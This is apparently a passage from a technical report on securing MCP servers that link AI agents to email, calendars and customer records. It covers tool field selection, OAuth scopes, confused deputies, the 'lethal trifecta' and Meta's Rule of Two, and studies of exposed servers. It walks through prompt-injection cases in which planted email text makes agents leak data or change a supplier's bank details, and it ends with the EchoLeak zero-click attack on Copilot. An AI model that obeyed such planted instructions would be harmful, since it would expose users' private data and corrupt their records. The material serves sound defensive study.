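Security checks can create more copies of the data. Google requires developers who use its servers to screen prompts and responses for malicious content, and offers a service called Model Armor to do this. If logging is turned on, Model Armor records the full content of each call, which Google warns could expose sensitive information. Developers who limit what the model receives would also need to consider who can read these logs.

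### A whole customer record and a three-field reply

Customer records make the choice of fields especially important, because one record holds information meant for different people. Suppose a sales employee asks an agent when the contract with Harbour Bakery, an invented customer, comes up for renewal and who looks after the account. A server that passes on the API's reply unchanged might return this:

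```json
{
  "id": "C-1042",
  "name": "Harbour Bakery",
  "contact": "Lena Fischer",
  "email": "lena@harbour-bakery.example",
  "mobile": "+44 20 7946 0142",
  "account_owner": "Tom Reed",
  "renewal_date": "2027-03-01",
  "annual_value": 48000,
  "maximum_discount": "18%",
  "payment_status": "31 days late",
  "internal_notes": "Talking to a competitor. Tom to call before Christmas.",
  "last_web_enquiry": "Could you deliver on Thursdays instead?"
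}
```

The question needs only three of the twelve fields:

```json
{
  "name": "Harbour Bakery",
  "account_owner": "Tom Reed",
  "renewal_date": "2027-03-01"
}
```

Both replies let the model answer correctly, but the first also puts the maximum discount and the internal notes into the conversation, where they stay while the model does other work. If the employee next asks for a friendly email to Lena Fischer about the renewal, the model might mention the 18% discount in it, even with no attacker involved. The second reply prevents this because it doesn't include the discount.

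The short reply also leaves out `last_web_enquiry`, which is untrusted content because anyone can write to it through the company's website. Returning the whole record would let an outsider put text in front of the model even when the employee only asked about a date. Outsiders may still have other routes after this field is removed. If customers type in their own company names when they register, `name` is untrusted content too.

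Returning a short reply instead of the whole record saves more tokens as the number of records grows. If a whole record takes 200 tokens and a short reply takes 40, the replies for 50 customers take 2,000 tokens instead of 10,000.

This works as a security limit only if the builder hard-codes the three fields in the server. If the tool has a `fields` argument, the model can use it to retrieve all twelve. The builder must also restrict which fields the model can filter by. If a search tool returns only names but accepts a minimum discount as a filter, the model could find out which customers may get more than 15% off without seeing the discount field.

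A fixed list of fields will sometimes omit something an employee needs. Someone in the accounts department may need to know that the bakery's payment is 31 days late, which the three-field tool doesn't show. The builder could add a second tool for payment status, which an administrator could permit for accounts staff and block for everyone else. The tool list gets longer, but each tool still has a clear limit on what it reveals.

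A tool that takes questions in ordinary language, such as `ask` on Microsoft's ten-tool server, doesn't offer this kind of control, because another agent decides what to include in the answer.

### Who can change the selection

Administrators can restrict both companies' servers, but in different ways. In the Microsoft 365 admin center, an administrator can allow or block a Work IQ server, and a block applies to every user and every agent. An agent cannot access a server until an administrator grants that server's permission. Microsoft says the option to allow or block servers may not be available in every region yet.

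Its overview is less clear about whether individual tools can be blocked. It mentions blocking "a Work IQ MCP tool or MCP server", but it also calls Work IQ Calendar a tool, so "tool" may mean a whole server. It describes no separate switch for sending, so a company that wants agents to read mail but not send it may have to block the sending tools in the host or a gateway.

Google lets Workspace administrators control which applications can connect, set policies on when users must review an agent's actions, set rules to prevent data loss, and view audit logs. A user's approval never overrides an administrator's block. Someone with a personal Gmail account has no administrator, and Google offers a quick setup that lets them connect an AI application on a single page. The approval forms and the host's settings matter more for these accounts because only the user reviews the connection.

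Google's choice of operations will affect more agents from 1 February 2027, when new terms will require AI agents, and any tools they drive, to reach Workspace data through Google's MCP servers (Smith; Lane, 2026). Until now, users who found the official Gmail server too limited could switch to another developer's. Such a server could still call the Gmail API directly after that date, but only within the lowest usage limits and in breach of the terms.

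Google relies largely on developers to declare that their software is an agent, by ticking a box when they register it. The Gmail server rejects requests from ordinary registered applications whose developers have not ticked the box. The terms also forbid disguising an agent as something else, and Google can cut off access or suspend the account of anyone who does so. These penalties discourage companies with a business to lose more than they do someone running a private script.

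The terms also govern what happens to data after a server has returned it, which developers cannot control by choosing which tools or fields to expose. According to Smith, developers may process Workspace data only for active tasks that the user has authorised. They must delete it when the user disconnects, and they may not train models on it. Google can also impose a 30-day limit on storing the search indexes, memories and user profiles that an agent builds from the data. Under that limit, an assistant that indexes a user's whole inbox to answer questions about last year's contracts would have to rebuild the index every month or do without it.

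## Credentials, scopes and the limits of a user's permissions

A server's tool list limits what a model can ask the server to do. The server's own access to the user's account depends on its credential, the key or token it presents to the API. Anyone who takes control of the server can use that credential for everything it allows, including operations that no tool offers.

### A read-only tool with a token that can send

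Suppose a builder writes a server with one tool, `search_messages`, for the invented mail service. The server calls the mail API using an access token, a string that a program attaches to its requests to show what it may do. This token has two scopes, or named permissions, `mail.read` and `mail.send`. The builder may have asked for `mail.send` because a later version would need it.

A model connected to this server cannot send mail, because the server has no tool for it. But the mail API checks the token, not the tool list, so it would accept a request to send mail from anyone who holds the token.

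| Who acts | If the token can read and send | If the token can only read |
|---|---|---|
| A manipulated model using the tool as built | Can read mail | Can read mail |
| The builder, after adding a sending tool in an update | Can read and send mail | Can read mail |
| An intruder who takes over the server | Can read and send mail | Can read mail |
| A thief who copies the token from a log | Can read and send mail | Can read mail |

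A short tool list stops only a manipulated model from sending mail. Stopping others who could use the server's token requires a narrower token, so an administrator reviewing a server needs to check its scopes as well as its tools. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) quotes Microsoft's warning against granting "full mailbox access where read-only would do".

### How a user connects a mailbox

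OAuth is a standard that lets users give a program limited access to an account without telling it their password. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a user who connects a mailbox to an AI application goes through these steps:

1. **Discovery.** The client sends the server a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a file that names its authorization server, the program that logs users in and issues tokens. The client then looks up where that program accepts logins.
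2. **Consent.** The client opens the login page in the user's browser. Its request names the scopes it wants and the MCP server where it will use the token. The user logs in and approves.
3. **Token.** The browser returns to the client with a short code, which the client exchanges for an access token.
4. **Call.** The client attaches the token to every request. The server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this particular server.
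5. **Expiry.** Once the token expires, the server refuses it. The client can get a new one without involving the user if it also received a refresh token. Otherwise, the user has to log in again.

The server's refusal in the discovery step might look like this, with the file's address left out:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="...", scope="mail.read"
```

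MCP requires clients to use PKCE, a safeguard meant to stop an attacker who intercepts the authorization code from exchanging it for a token. Before opening the browser, the client creates a random secret and sends the authorization server only a hash of it. To exchange the code, the client must then reveal the secret itself, which an attacker can't practically work out from the hash.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens, which limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. But a refresh token can keep an agent connected long after the user approved the access. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, expects refresh tokens to matter more for agents than for ordinary applications, since an agent may keep working on a task long after the user has left.

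These steps give the client a token for the MCP server. The server needs a separate token for the mail API and may send the user through a similar login to get it. The two tokens can have different scopes, so if the user gives the AI application only `mail.read` but the server's token includes `mail.send`, an intruder on the server can still send mail.

### Requests for further scopes

A client can start with few permissions and ask for more when it needs them. If the client's token covers only reading and the model calls a tool that sends mail, the server should refuse and name the missing scope:

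```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope", scope="mail.send"
```

The client can then take the user back to the login page to approve sending email. Under the Model Context Protocol, the client should request the new scope together with those it asked for earlier, so it doesn't lose access it still needs. As a result, tokens tend to gain permissions over time. If a user approves sending for one email in the morning, the agent may still have a token that can send when it summarises the inbox that afternoon.

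How narrowly a client starts also depends on the server. If the server doesn't name the scopes a request needs, the client should ask for every scope in the server's published list. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* justifies this on the grounds that a general-purpose client cannot judge which scopes a particular service requires, and that the user can still refuse. It also warns server builders against publishing every scope they have. If a server does so and never names the scopes a request needs, clients will ask for full access when they first connect.

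Scopes are often broader than the permission a user wants to give. A service that offers only `mail.read` and `mail.send` doesn't let the user limit an agent to reading one folder or sending only to colleagues. The protocol server has to enforce such limits itself, and Model Context Protocol lists relying on scopes alone as a common mistake.

### Why a server should not pass on a client's token

MCP forbids token passthrough, which would let a builder avoid the second login by forwarding the client's token to the mail API. A server must accept only tokens issued for it, and must use a separate token for any API it calls.

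If the mail API accepted the client's token, the client could call the API directly and bypass the restrictions the server's builder had set, such as the limit of twenty messages per search or the absence of a deletion tool. Model Context Protocol adds that the API's logs might attribute requests to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

A token that works in several places is also more useful to a thief. Suppose a user connects a mail server and a weather server, and both accept any token from the same authorization server. Whoever runs the weather server could take the token it receives and use it to read the user's mail. The mail server can prevent this by rejecting tokens issued for other servers. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes failures of this kind as the most common exploit in production, but gives no figures.

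### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the original example, which Hardy published in 1988. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory that also contained a billing file. A user who had no right to change the billing file named it as the place to save debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

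The paper's formal definition comes down to three conditions:

```text
The person making the request may not perform the action.
The program may perform it.
The request causes the program to perform it.
```

An agent that has more rights than its user can reveal data the user is not allowed to see. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent can open it because it also does administrative work. The agent should apply the employee's permissions to this request and refuse it.

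Prompt injection can create a confused deputy even if the agent has no more rights than its user, because the request comes from an outsider. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential, with nothing to indicate that a stranger's email prompted the payment. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the problem as one in which the agent is authorized but the use is not intended.

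MCP servers can also become confused deputies during login. Some servers use the same ID with another company's login service for every AI application that connects. If that service has stored the user's earlier approval of the server, it may skip its consent page, even when an attacker's application made the request. The attacker could then gain access to the user's account. The Model Context Protocol requires such servers to get the user's consent separately for each application, on a page that shows the application's name, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive the login result.

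### How servers log in

In the sample from July 2025, Mastouri and colleagues found that few official servers used OAuth to reach their companies' APIs. Of the 87 that relied entirely on REST, 42 (48.3%) used an API key, a fixed string that identifies an account or project. Another 15 (17.2%) used a bearer token, and nine (10.3%) used OAuth. Most of the others combined several credentials or used a cloud provider's login.

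The OAuth share is small partly because of how MCP works. Just over half of these servers ran only on the user's machine. Under MCP's guidelines, local servers should read credentials from their environment, such as a settings file, instead of following its OAuth procedure. With an API key, the user normally sees no consent page when connecting, and the server can do whatever the key allows. How far a user can restrict a key depends on the API.

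*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,973 publicly reachable servers found through search engines for internet-connected devices. OAuth protected 30.45% of them, and a fixed token or key protected 29%. The remaining 40.55% showed their tools without requiring a login.

Mastouri and colleagues recorded how servers log in to APIs, while Zhou and colleagues recorded how clients log in to servers, so the 10% and 30% figures don't show a rise in OAuth. A server can use an API key for a mail service and still let clients call its tools without logging in. The search engines also miss many servers on private networks.

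Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer-record server, intended for internal use. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers reported the missing login to the affected party.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 internet-facing servers and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. These 380 include servers protected by keys or fixed tokens, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. The difference probably reflects how the two studies chose their servers.

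The MCP specification released in July makes authorization optional, so a server does not have to require a login. A month earlier, SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) had reported that the new version would mandate OAuth 2.1.

### Flaws in OAuth logins

Using OAuth does not guarantee a safe login. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. They chose only servers with dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown application register itself with the authorization server, because they could test these without registering by hand. The results may therefore not hold for servers that approve each application in advance.

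| Flaw | Servers affected | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register any return address | 114 (95.8%) | An attacker receives the user's login code |
| The server accepts a login with no PKCE or a weak form of it | 81 (68.1%) | An intercepted code may be enough to get a token |
| The consent page does not show the return address | 72 (60.5%) | The user cannot see where the code will go |

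The return address is where the authorization server sends the code after the user approves. An attacker would usually still have to persuade the user to open a link and log in. The researchers confirmed the flaws without taking over real users' accounts. Nine of the flaws received entries in the public vulnerability register, seven of them because of unrestricted return addresses.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that authorization servers restrict return addresses, reject logins without PKCE and always show the user where the authorization code will go. They also recommend replacing dynamic registration, which MCP has since deprecated.

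### Authorization changes in 2026

The July 2026 version of MCP tightened several parts of the login. Tabata points out that the changes apply established OAuth practice. They matter more for agents because one AI application may connect to dozens of MCP servers that use different authorization servers.

Model Context Protocol clients must now check which authorization server issued a login response. Without this check, an attacker who runs one authorization server could trick a client into sending it a code issued by a legitimate server. The client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser, then compares it with the issuer named in the response. But authorization servers are only advised to include their name. If the name is missing and the server has not announced that it includes it, the client continues without the check. A later version of the protocol is expected to make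 the name compulsory.

A client must also store its own login credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them, and must not use them with any other. Otherwise, if an MCP server began pointing to a different authorization server, the client could reveal its old credentials to that authorization server.

#### Client metadata documents

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends replacing dynamic registration with client metadata documents. The application's maker publishes a small file with the application's name and permitted return addresses, and the file's web address identifies the application. The authorization server fetches the file during login and rejects any return address not listed there. An attacker can no longer register a return address under another application's name, because only someone who controls the maker's website can change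 the file.

The protection is weaker for desktop applications, which usually receive the code at an address on the user's own machine. The file cannot prove which program is listening there. A malicious program could claim to be a well-known application, and the consent page would show the familiar name. Authorization servers must therefore show the host name of the return address, and should add a warning when that address is on the user's machine.

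Servers can move to the new method gradually. Dynamic registration still works, and MCP allows at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

#### Centrally managed authorization

Companies can also decide centrally which servers employees may connect, instead of leaving the choice to each employee. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the company's identity provider, which employees already use to log in to work applications, controls who may use which MCP servers. The method builds on a draft internet standard, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026).

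An employee logs in to the AI application with a company account. When the application needs the mail server, it asks the identity provider for access. If company policy allows it, the provider returns a short-lived signed statement. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes this statement as confirming that this user may reach this server through this client. The application exchanges the statement for an ordinary access token, so the employee doesn't have to go through a separate consent page for each server.

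With central management, an administrator can withdraw access in one place when someone leaves the company. The Model Context Protocol describes the effect as immediate, but the published procedure does not include a check with the identity provider on every call. A token issued just before the change might therefore work until it expires, unless the server cancels it. Central management is optional and works only if both the AI application and the server's authorization system support it.

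The signed statement settles whether Ben from the sales department may use the mail server through an approved application, but not whether the agent should forward a particular message for him.

### Checking who owns a handle

A handle, such as the draft identifier that a model passes back in later calls, appears in the conversation as ordinary text, so other people might see it in a shared transcript or log. They might also guess it if the server numbers drafts in order.

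Suppose Ben and Carla use the same mail server, and Carla has a draft with the handle `1042`. Ben's agent calls `update_draft` with that number. If the server checks only that the draft exists, Ben's agent can change Carla's email. The server has to look for the draft among those that belong to the caller:

```text
unsafe:  find draft 1042
safe:    find draft 1042 owned by the user identified in the access token
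```

The server must take the user's identity from the verified token. If it took the identity from an argument in the call, the model could supply another user's name. Model Context Protocol also recommends long random handles that expire. These are harder to guess, but the server must still check that the user owns the handle.

If the server calls the mail API with Ben's own token, the API may catch the mistake, because Ben has no access to Carla's drafts. If the server uses one API key for the whole company, the API accepts the key and allows the change, so the server's check is the only protection. According to Zhou and colleagues, a separate study by Huang and colleagues found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored login without regard to who is calling, so such servers could not tell Ben from Carla.

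Kale (2026) warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that a handle planted or read through prompt injection is a valid credential. This is true only if the server skips the ownership check, which prevents a stranger who learns Carla's handle from using it. A planted instruction could still make Carla's own agent change the wrong draft. The server would allow the change because both the agent's token and the draft belong to Carla.

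### Whether an agent "inherits the user's permissions"

A common assurance is that agents inherit the user's permissions. This is a useful limit if the server uses a separate token for each user. An agent working for Ben then cannot open Carla's mailbox, even if it misunderstands a request or an attacker's email deceives it. With a shared API key, the limit holds only if the server itself correctly checks each user's rights.

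The permissions an agent inherits from its user may be far broader than its task requires. An employee may be allowed to read every customer record, email anyone and delete old files. If the employee received an email asking for the customer list to be sent to a stranger, they would probably refuse, but an agent with the same permissions might send it.

Suppose a mail server has tools for both reading and sending. The table compares an agent that has all of Ben's mail permissions with one whose tokens, both the client's and the server's, allow only reading:

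| What happens | Agent with all Ben's mail permissions | Agent that can only read Ben's mail |
|---|---|---|
| Ben asks to see Carla's mail | The API refuses | The API refuses |
| A planted instruction asks the agent to search Ben's private messages | The API allows it | The API allows it |
| A planted instruction asks the agent to email a stranger | The API allows it | The API refuses |

OAuth records a user's consent only when they connect the account or approve further scopes. Dissanayaka notes that an agent may act hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never imagined. The token still proves that the user granted access, but not that they wanted that particular action.

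*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving an agent only the permissions shared by everyone in the chain that delegated the work, and argues that this rules out confused deputies by design. The rule would solve the salary example, because the employee has no access to the database. In the invoice example, the user is allowed to make payments, so the rule helps only if the user delegated only read access and every agent in the chain keeps to that limit.

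It is safer to give an agent fewer permissions than its user has. If a user wants only summaries of incoming mail, a read-only token prevents the agent from sending or deleting anything through the mail API, even if the server later adds tools for doing so. The token still lets the agent read the whole mailbox, unless the mail service offers a narrower scope or the server restricts the agent to certain folders.

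## How separately harmless operations combine into a data leak

An agent with a read-only mail token can still send data out if the user also connects a server that fetches web pages, because a page request can carry text to whoever runs the website. A reviewer who looked at each server separately might approve both, since one reads mail and the other reads the web.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

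Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described the combination that makes such a leak possible. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving an agent all three of these capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally

Untrusted content brings in the attacker's instruction, private data gives the attacker something to steal, and external communication sends it out. Willison notes that data can leave in many ways besides email. Any tool that makes a web request can leak it, whether by calling an API or loading an image, and so can a tool that gives the user a link to click.

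Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule later that year. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context window, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval.

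The two formulations differ in several ways:

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| What the agent can do | Communicate externally | Communicate externally or change state |
| Harm covered | Data theft | The most serious effects of prompt injection, including unwanted actions |
| Period | Not specified | One session |
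| If all three are present | Avoid the combination | Supervise the agent |

Suppose an agent can read incoming mail and delete messages but can't send data out. It therefore doesn't meet Willison's condition, but it has all three of Meta's properties because deleting a message changes state.

The literal wording of Meta's rule also covers an agent that only saves drafts, since a new draft changes the mailbox. But in Meta's example, an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot satisfies the rule if a person checks each draft before it goes out.

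### Checking all the tools in a session

Either condition applies to everything the model can call, whichever server it comes from. Willison's version can be written as a check on the combined tool list:

```text
U = at least one tool can return text that an outsider wrote
P = at least one tool can return private data
O = at least one tool can carry data outside the organisation

A planted instruction could cause a leak if U, P and O are all true.
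```

One tool can fall into more than one category. Under the Rule of Two, the private-data category (P) also includes access to sensitive systems, and the outbound-communication category (O) also includes tools that change something.

| Tools in the session | Untrusted content | Private data | Outbound operation | All three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, with sending | Incoming mail | Mailbox | Sending mail | Yes |
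| Mail, without sending | Incoming mail | Mailbox | None | No |
| Mail without sending, plus a calendar | Incoming mail, invitations | Mailbox, calendar | Inviting an outsider to an event | Yes |
| Customer records plus web access | Web pages, customers' enquiries | Customer records | Requesting a web page | Yes |

The calendar server supplies the outbound operation that the mail server's builder left out, but only if its tools can add attendees from outside the organisation. If they can't, data can't leak by this route.

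A tool that fetches web pages is both a source of untrusted content and an outbound operation. Because it uses GET, a builder who sorts operations by HTTP method would class it as a read operation, and a read-only label on it would be accurate. Mastouri and colleagues found that official servers favor read operations, but this doesn't guarantee that a server has no outbound route.

A set of mail tools that leaves out sending passes the check only if the host adds no other route for data to leave. A host that loads images from the model's answers, or shows links in them, may provide one of the routes on Willison's list. The check should cover the host's built-in functions, such as web search or a browser, as well as the tools from servers.

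### Why the builder of one server cannot settle the matter

The builder of a mail server knows which tools that server has but not what else the user will connect. MCP's design isolates servers from each other, so the mail server can't detect a new calendar server and withdraw its search tool in response. The combination of tools can also change without the user doing anything, as when Google added email sending to its Gmail server.

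A builder can still avoid putting all three capabilities in one server. Beyond that, the outcome depends on the user, the administrator and the host. Willison notes that AI companies have usually fixed leaks in their own products by closing the outbound route, but they can't do this for users who combine tools themselves.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) gives an example with two servers in which checking either server alone misses the path from the attacker's text to the stolen file, because the path also runs through the host, its clients and the model's context. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, includes leaks through chains of individually harmless tools and places the remedy in the host.

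The host is well placed to run the check because it has the merged tool list, but it often lacks the information it needs. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers with 2,766 tools and found that 58.8% of the tools had no safety annotations. Of the 194 servers with any tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none.

Even complete labels would not be enough, because none of the four standard hints indicates that a tool returns private data. They cover whether a tool only reads, may destroy something, has no further effect when repeated, or deals with outside systems. Meta suggests that developers declare a Rule of Two configuration for tool calls, so that software can permit an action, refuse it or ask for approval, but the host would still have to trust each developer's declaration.

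### Dividing the tools among several agents

Dividing the tools among several agents doesn't prevent the combination if the agents pass text to one another. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) demonstrates this with five agents that handle a company's invoices. One agent reads suppliers' email, and the others check invoices against company records, coordinate the work, approve payments and make them. Each agent satisfies the Rule of Two by itself.

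Alhindi then traced where text could travel. An agent can hand text to another agent directly, or write it in a shared record that another agent reads. The team breaks the rule if any one agent meets all of these conditions:

```text
Untrusted text can reach the agent.
Private data can reach the agent.
The agent can change state or send something out.
```

Four of the five agents did. Alhindi tested the result with an email that contained a genuine invoice and a planted instruction to change the supplier's bank details. In 40 runs, the instruction reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and that agent changed the details 7 times.

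Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with an ordinary program that passed on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email. In another 40 runs, the planted instruction never reached an agent. The agents all used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. Newer models might follow the instruction less often, but the paths between the agents would be the same with any model.

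Shared records create a similar problem for a single agent working across sessions. If it saves a customer's message in a record on Monday and opens that record on Tuesday, the untrusted text enters the new session too. Starting a session with an empty context window therefore protects the user only if the check also treats saved text from outsiders as untrusted.

### How many servers have these capabilities

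Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, counted the public MCP servers that offer the capabilities needed for a leak. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two public directories and an open-source list, keeping only servers that run directly from a standard software package. They used three classes of tool that closely match Willison's condition:

| Class | What the tool can do | Confirmed tools | Servers with one |
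|---|---|---|---|
| External ingestion | Fetch text that an attacker could have written | 487 | 128 |
| Privacy access | Read sensitive files or the user's data | 406 | 155 |
| Network access | Send or publish text outside | 190 | 96 |

A language model read each server's tool descriptions and input schemas and proposed the classes. Three reviewers checked its proposals and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage identified 5,666 tools (46%) as potentially usable in a leak.

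The researchers then ran these tools in a real AI application to check whether they worked as described, using artificial sensitive data where possible. A model analysed the logs, and three reviewers checked its conclusions. The researchers confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7%) on 370 servers (27.2%). The 8.7% measures capabilities, not security flaws, since a tool for reading files is supposed to read them.

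The true share is probably higher, because the researchers could not confirm what a tool does if they could not run it. About 30% of the servers needed credentials for outside services that were hard to obtain, for example because registration required a company login or a credit card. Others needed databases or other software that would have been costly to set up, and some did not run reliably. Mail and customer-record servers usually need an account, so the count may miss many of the systems that matter most in an office. However, the share could also be overstated, because the reviewers saw the model's classification and reasoning before deciding and may have been more likely to agree with it.

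Only two servers had all three capabilities. For nearly all the others, a leak would need a tool from another server or a function of the host, which supports checking the whole session. However, two seems too low. The sample included 54 communication and email servers, but the researchers confirmed external ingestion on only three of them and privacy access on nine. A tool that reads incoming mail does both, so by the check above, any server that can read and send mail has all three capabilities.

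The chance of a dangerous combination rises quickly with the number of servers. If a user picked servers at random from this sample, the chance of having all three capabilities would be about 4% with five servers, 20% with ten and 60% with twenty. Real users don't choose at random, and an office worker who connects a mailbox and a web search already has all three.

An attack can fail even when the tools have the capabilities it needs. Zhao and colleagues tried ten combinations of tools ten times each, with the host set to run every call without asking. Nine combinations leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. They also tested one combination with seven models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most attempts. The researchers used only three versions of the planted text in this test, so an attacker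 who kept adjusting the text might have succeeded more often.

#### Later surveys

Newer surveys of MCP servers are larger but count other things. In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou and Zhao (2026) scanned 15,452 server repositories and confirmed 118 unsafe data paths in 87 servers. A builder can repair these flaws within individual servers, but a dangerous combination can consist entirely of servers that work correctly. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes another study that covered 67,057 registry entries and identified 833 vulnerable servers. The categories in Stein's survey don't show whether a tool can reach private data or send it out.

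The closest newer measurement concerns agent skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that users install in an agent. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, scanned 1,520 skills from one registry for forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. They found 651 skills that had no such combination on their own, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills did.

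Most of these warnings were false alarms. The scanner looked for patterns in code and text, so it could flag a capability that was only mentioned. After a person reviewed 200 of the warnings with help from two language models, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of all warnings pointed to a real risk, or roughly 4% of all pairs. The scan didn't check whether a skill reads untrusted content, so it covers only part of Willison's condition.

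### Whether the condition flags too many agents

A useful office agent has all three capabilities almost by definition, because it reads messages from outsiders, looks things up in company data and writes to people. *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* argues that people don't yet appreciate how much this restricts agents. It gives customer records and invoices as examples of private data, and customers' emails and suppliers' documents as examples of untrusted input. Meta concedes that some uses that people want will be hard to fit into its rule, such as background work where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

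One reply is that a builder can often narrow a capability without removing it. Meta describes three ways to do this for Email-Bot, each with its own weakness:

| What the builder narrows | What Email-Bot can do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Read mail only from trusted senders | An attacker may take over a trusted sender's account |
| Private data | Work without sensitive data, for instance in a test environment | It can't manage the user's real mailbox |
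| Outbound operations | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The person may approve without reading |

A list of trusted senders may not be enough, because an attacker could take over a trusted mailbox. Alhindi's test email simulated this by coming from the supplier's usual address.

An agent can also use the capabilities at different times. Meta describes an agent that starts with internet access and no private data, then loses the ability to communicate externally when it accesses internal systems. Such an agent could research delivery prices on the web, then compare them with a customer's contract. The restriction must last for the rest of the session, because any planted text stays in the model's context and could take effect as soon as an outbound operation became available again.

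Willison is stricter and tells users who combine tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because that rate is a failing grade in web security. His advice is the safest for someone who connects tools at home with no administrator to set rules, but it rules out an ordinary assistant that reads and answers email.

The condition is more useful for deciding which agents need closer review than for deciding what each one may do. It doesn't distinguish an agent that can read one folder of customer questions from one that can read the whole mailbox, though a leak from the second would usually be much worse. Reviewers have to judge separately how much data an agent can reach, who could receive it, and whether approval is needed.

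### Harm without a leak

Willison's condition also does not cover attacks that damage data without stealing it. In Alhindi's test, the agent changed a supplier's bank details, so the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the wrong account. An instruction to delete messages or enter false information in a customer record could also do serious damage without an outbound operation.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges this gap and praises Meta for closing it by adding the ability to change state. But he objects to the diagram in Meta's post, which originally labelled any combination of two properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted content and can change state may do harm even if it has no access to private data.

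Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule's second property covers any sensitive system, whether or not its data is private. An agent without that property could change only things that don't matter for security, such as those in an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

The reply works if builders classify systems as broadly as Ayzenberg does. An agent that reads customers' messages and can edit a shop's product catalogue could be manipulated into changing every price. A builder might not think of the catalogue as sensitive because it is public, but would have to count it as a sensitive system because of the damage a false entry could do.

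Because the rule covers more kinds of harm, it flags even more agents. Many operations on official servers change or delete something but offer no obvious way to send data out. An administrator could use Willison's condition to look for possible leaks and Meta's to look for possible damage, and respond differently to each. Blocking outbound operations would address a leak, while a backup or an undo function might be enough for some changes.

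Neither condition covers mistakes that happen without an attacker. An agent needs only private data and an outbound operation to reveal a customer's maximum discount in a friendly email, so removing untrusted content from the session would not prevent the leak. *MCPHunt* (2026) examines a related problem with 135 tasks in which data can cross from one server to another, even though each call is harmless on its own.

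## Disclosed failures in connected email, calendar, customer-record and document systems

Since 2025, researchers and companies have published several failures in products that connect a language model to email, calendars, customer records or documents. In some, the software worked as designed, but text written by an outsider misled the model. In others, the server itself was faulty or malicious. The owners have since fixed the flaws described here, and the author of the malicious package withdrew it.

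These cases cannot be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because researchers tend to test well-known products, companies usually prefer flaws to be published after they are fixed, and attackers who steal data have no reason to disclose it.

The cases of misleading text come from Microsoft 365 Copilot, Salesforce Agentforce, ChatGPT and Gemini, which are complete products rather than MCP servers. In each, one company chose the operations, ran the agent and built the screen that shows its answers. The causes still apply to protocol servers, because agents that use them can also read outsiders' text while they have access to private data.

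### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot answers questions using a company's own mail and documents. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), it could read the user's email and any file the user could open, but could not send email.

An outsider could get text into the model's context by emailing an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents. Researchers call such an attack zero-click because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, though they still have to use the assistant.

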